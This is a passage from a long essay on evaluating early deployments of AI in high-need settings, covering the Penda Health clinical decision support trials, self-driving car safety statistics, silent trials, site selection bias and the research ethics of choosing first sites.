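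Eye screening looks for one disease with a known treatment. The benefit of a general assistant for clinicians is harder to measure, because it may help a little with hundreds of conditions. The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training followed by a supervised internship.

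Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. It displays a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing but can ignore the advice. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Her claim about what would have happened without the tool can't be checked for a single child, but comparing thousands of visits with and without it avoids this problem.

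*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where a randomly chosen half of the clinicians had an AI decision support tool. A panel of 108 physicians judged the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which had involved AI. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, or about 22,000 fewer such visits a year if all of Penda's clinicians had the tool.

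Reviewers identified these errors from clinicians' notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better note-taking. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often about whether a note contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

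Patients did not report a clear difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a gap that chance could easily produce. About 60 percent of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' later behavior can also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9 percent compared with 12.3 percent), presumably because they had got the pills they wanted.

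*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which measured health outcomes directly. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death.

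| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2 percent) | 94 (2.0 percent) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate for treatment failure favored the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. They designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

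Expert reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. They also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in fewer than one case in five, and the reviewers thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. That may be partly why better advice did not measurably improve health. A 14-day follow-up would also miss many slow benefits, such as treating a heart defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

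So Penda has good evidence of better records, reasonable evidence of better decisions and no firm evidence yet of healthier patients. The tool may still be worth having there, because it cost about four cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the AI might do more good in poorer clinics, since Penda's care was already fairly strong. That is plausible because clinics with worse care have more room to improve, but they may also be less able to act on the advice. Penda had laboratories, pharmacies and managers who coached clinicians to act on the alerts. In the first month of the 2025 study, before the coaching began, treatment errors were only about 4 percent lower in the AI group, a difference that could have been due to chance.

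### The cost of waiting

If a system is better than the comparator, people lose that benefit for every month it is delayed. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organization, tried to estimate that loss for self-driving cars. *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes their model, which compared 500 scenarios. One policy lets consumers use the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The alternative waits until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. The scenarios differ in how the cars are introduced, how fast people adopt them and how fast they improve. The model assumes that the cars improve sooner if they are already on the road.

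Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes results in which early release would prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Over 15 years, early release led to fewer deaths than waiting in nearly all conditions. In the long term, waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in any scenario. At best the totals were similar, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

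A much simpler calculation shows where savings on that scale could come from. About 35,000 people a year were dying on American roads when RAND built the model. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10 percent safer, they would prevent 350 deaths a year, or 1,750 over five years. If they did half the driving and were 90 percent safer, they would prevent 15,750 deaths a year. If early release also brought that second stage forward by five years, it would save almost 79,000 lives. Nearly all the benefit of early release would then come from faster improvement and adoption.

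The argument therefore depends on the assumption about learning. If developers can learn just as quickly from simulation, closed sites and cars with a safety driver, waiting leads to 1,750 more deaths in this example, instead of 79,000. Early release could even delay the good cars, if a few terrible crashes turned the public against the technology. A two-year delay would lead to 31,500 more deaths, 18 times the number of lives the early cars had saved.

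A developer would also struggle to show that its cars had reached the 10 percent mark. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive more than 20 billion miles to show a 10 percent lower death rate with 95 percent confidence. Crashes and injuries are more common and can be measured sooner, but they may not fall at the same rate as deaths. In practice, a rule that permits release at 10 percent would allow some cars that are worse than human drivers onto the road.

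Comparing a self-driving car with the "average human driver" can also overstate its benefit, because that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars without automatic braking. If a self-driving taxi mostly replaces trips by sober professional drivers in new cars, it could be 10 percent safer than the average and still more dangerous than what it replaces. Ordinary cars also get safer over time, so the baseline may have improved by the time self-driving cars arrive.

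RAND's model addresses when to allow general use. Choosing where to begin adds an option between general release and waiting, such as starting with 100 cars in one district. The model remains useful because it treats delay as a harm that somebody has to estimate. A regulator who blocks a first deployment should have to say how many people will go without the benefit, just as the developer has to say how many people the deployment might harm.

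### When "better than nothing" fails

The usual argument for using an imperfect system in a poor setting is that it is better than nothing. This is often right, and rejecting the system because a rich country would expect more can leave people with no care. But the argument holds only if people would otherwise have nothing and the system does more good than harm.

Sometimes a cheap, proven alternative is available. In 2019 and 2020, well before AI Consult, Penda added simple decision trees to its record system to remind clinicians of the guidelines for common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that within 12 months, and with the help of other quality work, adherence to those guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40 percent to more than 90 percent. Penda later turned to AI because the reminders covered too few conditions. But a clinic that has neither tool should compare the AI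 with the reminders rather than with having no tool.

The usual reply is that an alternative doesn't help patients if nobody will supply it. That is fair, and we can test whether it applies by asking who would supply the alternative, at what price and by when. If the health ministry has budgeted for remote graders and set a start date, the AI has to do better than those graders would. But the AI should still be compared with whatever patients get now if the only case for the alternative is that the ministry ought to hire graders.

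The AI may also replace better care. Eye-screening software looks for one disease, whereas an eye doctor may notice others. In Abràmoff and colleagues' trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. The software did not flag 6 of them, because it was not designed to. A patient who would not have seen an eye doctor anyway loses nothing, but one who skips a full exam because the AI found no disease may lose a good deal. Among Wolf and colleagues' patients, 57 percent of the AI group said they were likely to choose a specialist's exam next time, compared with 80 percent of those in the referral group who had completed one. The second figure comes from only 15 people, so the difference is worth monitoring but may be due to chance.

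AI can also displace staff and investment. A ministry that buys software may put off training people, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on AI could lose skills. But early evidence from Penda suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes, because the share of AI-group visits that started with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent over the 2025 study. Defenders of early deployment can also point out that there is little to displace, since sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. This argument is strong now but weaker over the next ten years, because a government that thinks software has solved the problem may never hire the missing doctors.

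The most common failure is probably a diagnosis without follow-up. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier remote screening programs in which only 5 to 30 percent of patients who tested positive went on to see a specialist. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with diabetes, 200 have eye disease that needs attention. The AI examines everyone and flags 87 percent of the 200, or 174 people. Without it, some patients go straight to a specialist, who detects the disease in 73 percent of those who have it, the highest of the three rates that Abràmoff and colleagues cite. The table shows how many of the 200 see a specialist who knows they have the disease, assuming that the AI exam replaces direct visits.

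| Patients who see a specialist under usual care | Without the AI | With the AI, if 64 percent of those flagged attend | With the AI, if 30 percent attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 73 | 111 | 52 |
| 22 percent | 32 | 111 | 52 |

Where half of patients already go, the AI makes things worse unless at least 42 percent of those it flags attend, but where only 22 percent go, it helps even with poor attendance. The figures come from different populations, so the exact numbers mean little, but whether the same software helps or harms can clearly vary from town to town.

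An AI can still be useful where specialists are scarce, because it can make each appointment much more valuable by choosing who gets one. Suppose the only eye doctor within reach can see 100 of the 1,000 patients this year. If the 100 are chosen at random, about 20 will be ill and the doctor will recognize 15 of them. If they are chosen from the AI's list, which includes 74 healthy people because the AI's specificity is 90.7 percent, about 70 will be ill.

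If there are no appointments, the system saves nobody's sight. The clinic will have told 174 people that they may go blind, frightening 74 who are healthy, and falsely reassured 26 who are ill. People who have had no exam at least know that they haven't been checked. A diagnosis might lead patients to control their blood sugar more carefully, and a long list of untreated cases might persuade a ministry to send an eye doctor, but neither is certain enough to justify the deployment alone. It would be better to arrange the appointments before switching the system on.

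## Judging what a setting teaches and whether it carries over

Suppose a clinic has used eye-screening software on 250 patients without a known mistake, and the health ministry is deciding whether to install it in 500 other clinics. The decision depends on how much can be learned from 250 cases about the software's reliability at this clinic, and on whether the other clinics are similar enough for the result to apply there.

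### How much a clean record proves

Software that fails one patient in 100 has about an 8 percent chance (0.99^250) of getting 250 patients in a row right, so the clinic could have software that bad and have been lucky. At a failure rate of 1.2 percent, the chance of a clean record drops to 5 percent. Statisticians conventionally rule out failure rates that make the observed record less likely than that, so they would say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1.2 percent.

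The same reasoning works for any number of cases. If n is the number of cases, the highest failure rate p that remains plausible after a clean record is given by

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. The paper gives the rule for more than 30 cases. With fewer, the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* is better. For ten cases with no adverse events, the formula gives a limit of 26 percent, while the rule of three gives 30 percent.

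| Cases without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Failures this would allow in a million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2 percent | 12,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 percent | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 300 |

These figures are upper limits, and the software's true failure rate may be far lower. One failure in 2,000 cases raises the limit from 0.15 percent to about 0.24 percent, which is less than people tend to expect, and it gives the developer a mistake to learn from.

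The rule assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The remote clinic in the earlier example learned of only one in ten of its missed findings. At that rate of detection, 2,000 scans with no known miss provide about as much evidence as 200 checked scans with no miss, and the limit rises from 0.15 percent to 1.5 percent.

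Future cases also have to resemble past ones. The rule applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If only 100 of the 2,000 patients were children, the limit for children is 3 percent, 20 times the overall figure. If the developer updates the software, the count starts again for anything the update could have changed.

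### Why rare failures take so long to rule out

Testing whether self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers takes an enormous number of miles, because even bad drivers rarely kill anyone. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock started from the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2015 Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers.

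The test is also so hard to pass that a car exactly as safe as a human driver would fail 19 times out of 20, since about three people would die over 275 million miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated that measuring the cars' death rate to within 20 percent, if it were close to the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles. The same fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far, and 96 people would die. They conclude that test driving alone can't establish that the cars are safe enough before the public uses them, and that developers need other kinds of evidence.

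A quiet first setting protects people, but it makes this problem worse. The rule of three also works in reverse, so a system needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of encountering a hazard that affects one case in 1,000. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that the eye-screening software misreads, a hospital with 20,000 patients a year will probably see such a patient within eight weeks, while a clinic with 200 a year might have to wait 15 years.

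Developers can reduce this conflict by choosing settings where somebody catches the mistakes. In the earlier example, the city hospital's radiologist gave the developer 190 mistakes to study. The developer would have heard of only two from the remote clinic, where twice as many patients went home undiagnosed. But the hospital's patients needed the program much less, since a radiologist was reading their scans anyway.

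### Learning without exposing anyone

A simulator can produce rare hazards on demand. A fleet of 100 cars that drives day and night would meet a once-in-a-million-miles hazard, such as a child running out from behind a particular kind of truck, about 22 times a year. A simulator can run the scene 10,000 times overnight, with different speeds and lighting, without endangering anyone. But it contains only the hazards its designers thought to include, and its pedestrians may not behave like real ones. Even a million simulated successes are therefore weak evidence about anything the designers left out, though a failure is usually worth investigating. Developers can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with results from the first site. If it predicted that the car would brake sharply twice a week and the car does so twice a day, they shouldn't rely on its other predictions either.

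*STEP* (2026) describes silent trials, in which a developer freezes the AI system and runs it on live data in its intended setting, but hides its output from the clinicians. Patients get the care they would have had anyway, and the developer can compare the system's answers with what the clinicians decided and what later happened.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a silent trial can reveal. The model it describes examines ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery. In development, when given one obstructed kidney and one without an obstruction, the model ranked the obstructed one higher 90 percent of the time. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys in 2020, that figure fell to 50 percent, no better than chance. The model was flagging every kidney as obstructed. It therefore caught every case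 that needed surgery, which might have sounded impressive on its own, but it was wrong about the other 387.

The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more obstructions on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the figure only to 51 percent. Most of the problem was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the figure to about 85 percent. After retraining, the model reached at least 91 percent in another silent trial, on 711 kidneys. Few people choosing a hospital would think to ask about file formats, but the team found the fault before the model had influenced any child's care.

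Silent running also helps people decide how to use a system. A British hospital service evaluated software that prioritizes chest X-rays with signs of lung cancer, before radiologists saw any of the software's output. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the results helped the service choose the software's settings and prepare its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use.

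A chatbot is harder to run silently because somebody has to ask it a question. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes one solution, from Singapore General Hospital. Five nurses and five junior doctors worked with a senior doctor to reach decisions about patients due for surgery, then put their questions to the chatbot and recorded whether its advice matched. This protects the current patient, but a nurse who has read 50 of the chatbot's answers may think differently about the next one.

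Many silent trials are less informative than they could be. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures of performance, but far fewer checked the system's output against the clinical truth at the site. Without that check, the developer may learn only how often the system agrees with the staff, who make mistakes too. There are no formal guidelines for these trials. Lana Tikhomirov, a researcher on the review, called this absence "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

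Even a good silent trial doesn't show how people will respond to a system's output. It can establish how accurate the system is locally, how it performs for different groups of patients and how many alerts it would produce, according to *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*. But once staff act on the output, someone has to test whether they and the software together improve patients' health, ideally in a randomized trial. A silent trial could not have revealed that clinicians in Nairobi would fully follow fewer than one in five of AI Consult's red alerts. In live use, close agreement between staff and software may mean that the software is right or that the staff have stopped checking.

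Silent running is also difficult in some of the settings that most need a new system. A remote clinic without a radiologist has no expert decisions to compare with the program's, so somebody elsewhere has to read the scans. For cars, the method works only up to the first disagreement. If the software would have turned left and the human driver goes straight, nobody finds out how other drivers would have reacted to the turn. A hospital also has to decide in advance who will review disagreements and how soon, or a researcher may discover months later that the software spotted a cancer the radiologist missed.

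### Why the first sites are rarely typical

Results from a first site may not carry over to later sites, no matter how many cases it provides, because developers don't choose first sites at random. Site selection bias is the error caused when first sites differ from later ones in ways that change the results.

The best measurement of this bias comes from Allcott (2015), who studied the company Opower in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*. Opower mails people a two-page letter that compares their electricity use with that of 100 neighbors in houses of similar size and gives tips for using less. By February 2013, 58 American utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households, about one in 12 in the country. The letters were much the same everywhere, so large differences in their effect probably came from the places and their residents.

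In the first ten trials, which covered 508,000 households in different parts of the country, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7 percent. The average saving was 1.26 percent in the next 101 trials, and 1.05 percent in the 46 that began after January 2012. A national forecast based on the first ten sites would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million, even though most people would consider ten successful randomized trials very strong evidence.

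That range already includes attempts to correct for differences between households. Homes with electric heating saved more, and the later sites had more of them, so one of Allcott's corrections raised the forecast to about 1.9 percent, even further from the actual savings.

Some of the decline happened within utilities. Many began with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut, and then sent letters to everyone else. On average, each new group of customers saved 0.09 percentage points less than the group before. Utilities in wealthy, environmentally minded areas were also more likely to sign up early, and their customers responded more strongly. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers responded less, perhaps because they were less engaged with the company.

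Hardly anyone intended this. Opower's founders talked to 50 to 100 utilities to get their first ten and had little idea how the effects would vary. Allcott could not fully explain the pattern afterward either, since the utility features he could measure accounted for just under a third of the decline. He warns that even 111 trials may not be enough for an unbiased national forecast.

The same thing happens in medicine. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. Allcott cites a later study that found that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and that some patients there might have done better with drugs.

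An AI developer's first customers are likely to differ from later ones. They may have better equipment, for example, or a doctor who pushed for the purchase and will make sure that colleagues use the system properly. Early results can either overstate or understate how well a system will do later. A self-driving car that starts in a crowded city center may do better in the next ten cities. A system that starts in a high-need niche may look more beneficial than it will be elsewhere, because the existing alternatives there are so poor.

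In the Opower data, randomized trials at other sites predicted a site's result better than a non-randomized study at the site itself did, so Allcott doesn't conclude that randomized trials are a waste of money.

### When a result carries over

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a result from one population applies to another. They call this transportability. Their method starts with a diagram of everything thought to affect the outcome. The analyst marks where the two populations differ, then checks whether the available measurements can correct for those differences.

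Suppose a program misses something serious in 1 percent of scans from new machines and 4 percent of scans from old ones. At the first hospital, 90 percent of scans come from new machines, so the overall rate is 1.3 percent. In a rural district where 70 percent come from old machines, the expected rate is

0.3 × 1 percent + 0.7 × 4 percent = 3.1 percent

The developer can work this out without a new trial if the age of the machine is the only difference that matters. Some differences need no correction. For example, people in the district may speak another language, but that doesn't affect a program whose only input is their scans.

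Other differences make correction impossible. If the first hospital had no old machines, the developer wouldn't have the 4 percent figure. Or the district's technicians may have less training and take blurrier scans on every machine. Unless somebody has measured the effect of blur, the developer can't allow for it and may not even know it is there.

Correcting a forecast for the wrong factor can be worse than not correcting it. Suppose the first hospital happens to send its older patients to its old machines. Its records will then show more misses among older patients, although age itself makes no difference. If the rural district has younger patients but mostly old machines, correcting for age will lower the forecast miss rate when it should rise.

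Allcott states two similar requirements. Every kind of case in the target population must also occur at the first sites, and cases of the same kind must have the same average result in both. With one first site, the second requirement means that the site and the target must be alike in every way that affects the result, which he considers rarely plausible. With many sites, the differences between them can average out, but only if the sites did not in effect select themselves.

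### Picking sites that represent the rest

A ministry or developer that can afford trials at several sites can choose them to resemble the places where the system will eventually be used. Suppose a ministry wants to use the scan-reading program in 40 clinics of equal size and can pay for trials in four. The miss rates below are the true ones, which the ministry doesn't yet know.

| Type of clinic | Clinics | Miss rate | Trial sites if the ministry takes volunteers | Trial sites if it chooses by type |
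|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | 10 | 1 percent | 3 | 1 |
| Old scanner, trained technician | 18 | 3 percent | 1 | 2 |
| Old scanner, untrained staff | 12 | 6 percent | 0 | 1 |

The average across all 40 clinics is 3.4 percent. The volunteers' average is 1.5 percent, which would lead the ministry to expect fewer than half of the misses that will occur. If it instead chooses clinics by type and weights each type by its number of clinics, it gets 3.4 percent. Real clinics of the same type also differ, so the estimate would be close but not exact.

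Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Ideally the ministry draws the clinics at random within each type, which also gives some protection against unmeasured differences. When there are too many features for a simple table, Elizabeth Tipton recommends having a computer group similar sites into clusters and recruiting from every cluster. Naoki Egami and Diana Da In Lee's newer method, synthetic purposive sampling, looks for the few sites whose weighted average comes closest to the sites left out. It makes good use of a small budget, but it can balance only the features it is given.

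Allcott tested random selection on the Opower data by using a smaller number of trials to predict the average of all 111. Sites drawn at random predicted that average better than the same number of sites taken in the order they had joined, and the gap closed only when the last 10 to 30 sites were added. Sorting sites by their customers' wealth and environmentalism before drawing them reduced the error by about another 6.5 percent when fewer than 14 were drawn. Statistically correcting the early results was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites.

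A clinic that the ministry picks at random may refuse to take part. Allcott suggests trying harder to recruit reluctant sites, since their reasons for refusing may be connected with how well the program would work there. A representative sample also raises a safety concern, because it includes the clinics where the system is most likely to fail. The ministry can address much of this concern by running the program silently in those clinics while the better-equipped ones use it live. A developer that can deploy at only one site at a time can't have a representative sample, but it can choose a second site that differs from the first in whatever seems most likely to matter.

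### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy had a different site selection problem because it was tested on better images than clinics could produce. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the software with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening program. The images came from the country and patients the software was meant to serve, but all of them were "gradable," meaning clear enough to judge.

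Google then worked with Thailand's health ministry to study the software in use at clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics and found that the software needed better images than clinics with limited resources could always supply. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that poor lighting led to ungradable images and frustrated the staff, and that bad internet connections delayed screening and forced some patients to return another day. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that the software was 90 percent accurate and rejected more than 20 percent of images.

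Suppose each patient has one photograph and the software correctly assesses 90 percent of the photographs it accepts. Of 1,000 patients, 200 would get no result because the software rejected their photographs, and 720 would get a correct result. Its accuracy on accepted photographs would still be 90 percent, but a patient would have only a 72 percent chance of getting a correct result.

Rejecting a blurred photograph is a reasonable precaution, because a wrong guess could send home somebody who is going blind. But the patient may then have to lose another day's work and travel to a specialist. A stricter threshold for image quality reduces wrong answers but increases wasted journeys. The right balance depends on how far away the specialist is, which a developer can't learn from a set of stored images.

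The software's accuracy held up better than its convenience. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on a later prospective study, accepts that the data support the system's robustness. Judged against a panel of three American retina specialists, the software correctly cleared about 95 percent of patients without serious disease, nearly the same share as the human readers. The commentary treats the wider advantages as unsettled, including whether the software saves graders' time and whether patients who get an immediate result are more likely to go to a specialist. The Rwandan trial described earlier suggests that they are.

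### Questions to ask of a site

The developer should list the hazards the system will meet in wide use and estimate how often each occurs at the proposed site. The sunny Phoenix suburbs where Waymo began its driverless taxi service, for example, have few of the hazards of central San Francisco, where Cruise started. For the scan-reading program at a remote clinic with 2,000 scans a year, the list might look like this.

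| Hazard | Cases a year | Failure rate still possible after a clean year | Another way to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 2,000 | 0.15 percent | None needed |
| Child patient | 100 | 3 percent | Silent running at a children's hospital |
| Metal implant | 20 | 14 percent | Stored scans from other hospitals |
| New scanner's file format | 0 | Any | Silent running at the city hospital |

These limits hold only if somebody checks every scan. A single figure for all 2,000 scans would hide how little anyone can learn from the clinic about children or implants.

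The developer, and anyone reviewing its choice, should be able to answer these questions about a site:

- Which of the hazards of wide use does it contain, and how many cases of each will come up before the next decision?
- Which hazards does it lack, and where else could the developer study them?
- Would anyone at the site notice a failure and report it to the developer?
- Why did this site agree when others didn't, and could the same reason make the results look better?
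- Has the system run silently on this site's own equipment, including the cases it refused to judge?

Some hazards will be missing from the site and impossible to study safely anywhere else. The system should not be permitted to handle cases that involve them, even after its use widens. For example, a scan-reading program that nobody has tested on children should pass every child's scan to a radiologist.

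## Checking who bears the early risk and who gets the early benefit

If a scan-reading program passes every child's scan to a radiologist, its mistakes can't hurt children in a city hospital. At a remote clinic with no radiologist, the same rule means nobody reads the children's scans. The clinic's children might gain more than anyone from an early trial, but they would have little protection if it went badly. Their parents can't easily take them elsewhere, may never learn that the program missed something, and probably couldn't afford to sue.

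In high-need niches, the people in greatest need often gain most from early access and are least able to refuse it, complain about it or obtain compensation. A good overall result doesn't show that a deployment is fair to them. A system that saves ten lives a year and causes two deaths has the same net result whether those deaths occur among the people it serves or in a neighboring village that gets nothing from it.

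### The rules of research ethics

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. A US government commission wrote the Belmont Report (1979) after the public learned that health officials in the Tuskegee study had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. The report tells researchers to check whether they are choosing a group because it is easy to reach, in a weak position or easy to manipulate, rather than for reasons related to the problem they are studying. It also says that research should not rely unduly on groups that are unlikely to benefit from the results.

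A developer can test its choice of site by asking whether it would still choose that site if the residents could sue as easily as people in a rich suburb. The answer is yes for a hospital that keeps running out of blood, because the shortage is the reason for sending drones there, but no for a district that a company picked because nobody there complains.

In 2004, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed eight principles for research in poor countries. Van de Poel lists them as collaborative partnership, social value, scientific validity, fair selection of participants, a favorable ratio of risk to benefit, independent review, informed consent and respect for participants. Emanuel's group holds that each principle is necessary for research to be ethical and that together they are sufficient. On this view, a study that selects its participants unfairly is unethical even if they all consent.

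The World Medical Association revised its Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known ethics code for medical research, in October 2024. Under the current text, research on especially vulnerable people must respond to their health needs, and they must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should include them only if the study can't be done with less vulnerable people or if leaving them out would make existing disparities worse. Before a trial starts, sponsors must also arrange for participants to keep getting a treatment afterward if it worked and they still need it. An ethics committee must approve any exception to this requirement.

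The WMA's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* lists community engagement and global justice among the main changes. The Publication Plan's *Redefining research ethics for a fairer future* (2025) reports some critics' complaint that the revision doesn't address how to ensure that participants and their communities benefit.

The guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), last revised in 2016, set a stricter standard for access after a study. Under them, sponsors working in poor settings should make every effort to bring a successful product to the whole community, including the participants. For an AI system, that means a participating clinic should keep the software after the study ends, and nearby clinics should have a realistic way to get it.

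### When bystanders and whole districts take part

These rules depend on researchers having a list of participants. A drone operator has no such list for the villagers under its route, so van de Poel replaces individual consent with collective approval and extra protection for minorities.

The CIOMS guidelines cover a similar problem in trials that assign whole villages or clinics to a treatment. They let an ethics committee waive individual consent if the study would be impractical without the waiver, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. Suppose a drone that meets the regulators' target of one death per million flight hours spends an hour a day over a village of 100 people. Each villager's chance of being killed by it is about 1 in 270,000 a year, compared with roughly 1 in 9,000 for an American on the roads. That risk could reasonably count as minimal, but only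 if the drone meets the target, which is hard to know at a first site.

Collective approval can override the people most exposed to the risk. In a town of 10,000, 300 people might live beside the launch site while the other 9,700 mostly enjoy the deliveries. A vote could pass with 60 percent in favor even if all 300 opposed it. The council could count the neighbors' views separately, or vary the routes so that each street gets a share of the noise. If the streets are equally crowded, varying the routes barely changes the total expected harm, but it stops one street from bearing all of it.

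Closed sites mostly avoid putting bystanders at risk, but their staff may not be free to refuse it. A miner who would lose their job for refusing to work beside a driverless truck has not freely accepted the risk. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* (Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues, 2023) applies van de Poel's framework to warehouses and notes that employees can feel pressured to accept things their contracts don't mention. It cites a finding that between 2016 and 2019, serious injury rates were 50 percent higher at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without. The robots may not have caused the whole difference, since Amazon could have put them in its busiest warehouses.

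Benefits can also be uneven within a district. By December 2024, a South African program that uses AI to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays had screened more than 450,000 people from 33 mobile clinics. Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026) warns that a seemingly objective measure of need may instead show who can reach a clinic. If the sickest people are too weak to walk to the van, the program's records will not include them, and planners who rely on those records will send the van to the wrong places.

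### Kano: consent in an emergency

In 1996 the American drug company Pfizer tested a new antibiotic, trovafloxacin (sold as Trovan), during a meningitis epidemic in Kano, in northern Nigeria. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) reports that, of 200 children, half received the new drug and half received ceftriaxone, the standard treatment. Five children on trovafloxacin died, as did six on ceftriaxone.

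Those figures don't show that trovafloxacin, the new drug, was more dangerous. With 100 children in each group, they are compatible with it raising the death rate by about five percentage points or lowering it by about seven. The main complaint against Pfizer was that it had experimented on children without their parents' informed consent.

*Economics and industry do not mean ethical conduct in clinical trials* reports that Pfizer organized the trial in six weeks, while planning one in the United States would have taken a year or more. Nobody had used trovafloxacin for meningitis before, and injected chloramphenicol was already a proven treatment for poor settings. *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* recounts that the families later said nobody had told them their children were in a trial, or that effective treatment was available free in the same hospital. *Ethics,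 emergencies and Ebola clinical trials* adds that the trial had no Nigerian ethical clearance. Pfizer maintained that it had acted in the children's best interests and had put no patient's health at risk.

An emergency weakens consent. The parent of a dying child will agree to almost anything a doctor offers, and in a crowded ward it is hard to tell a researcher from a doctor. Researchers in a hurry are also tempted to skip the ethics committee, which might have insisted that someone explain the alternatives in the parents' own language. If the families' account is right, they thought they were choosing between Pfizer's drug and nothing, when a proven treatment was available in the same building.

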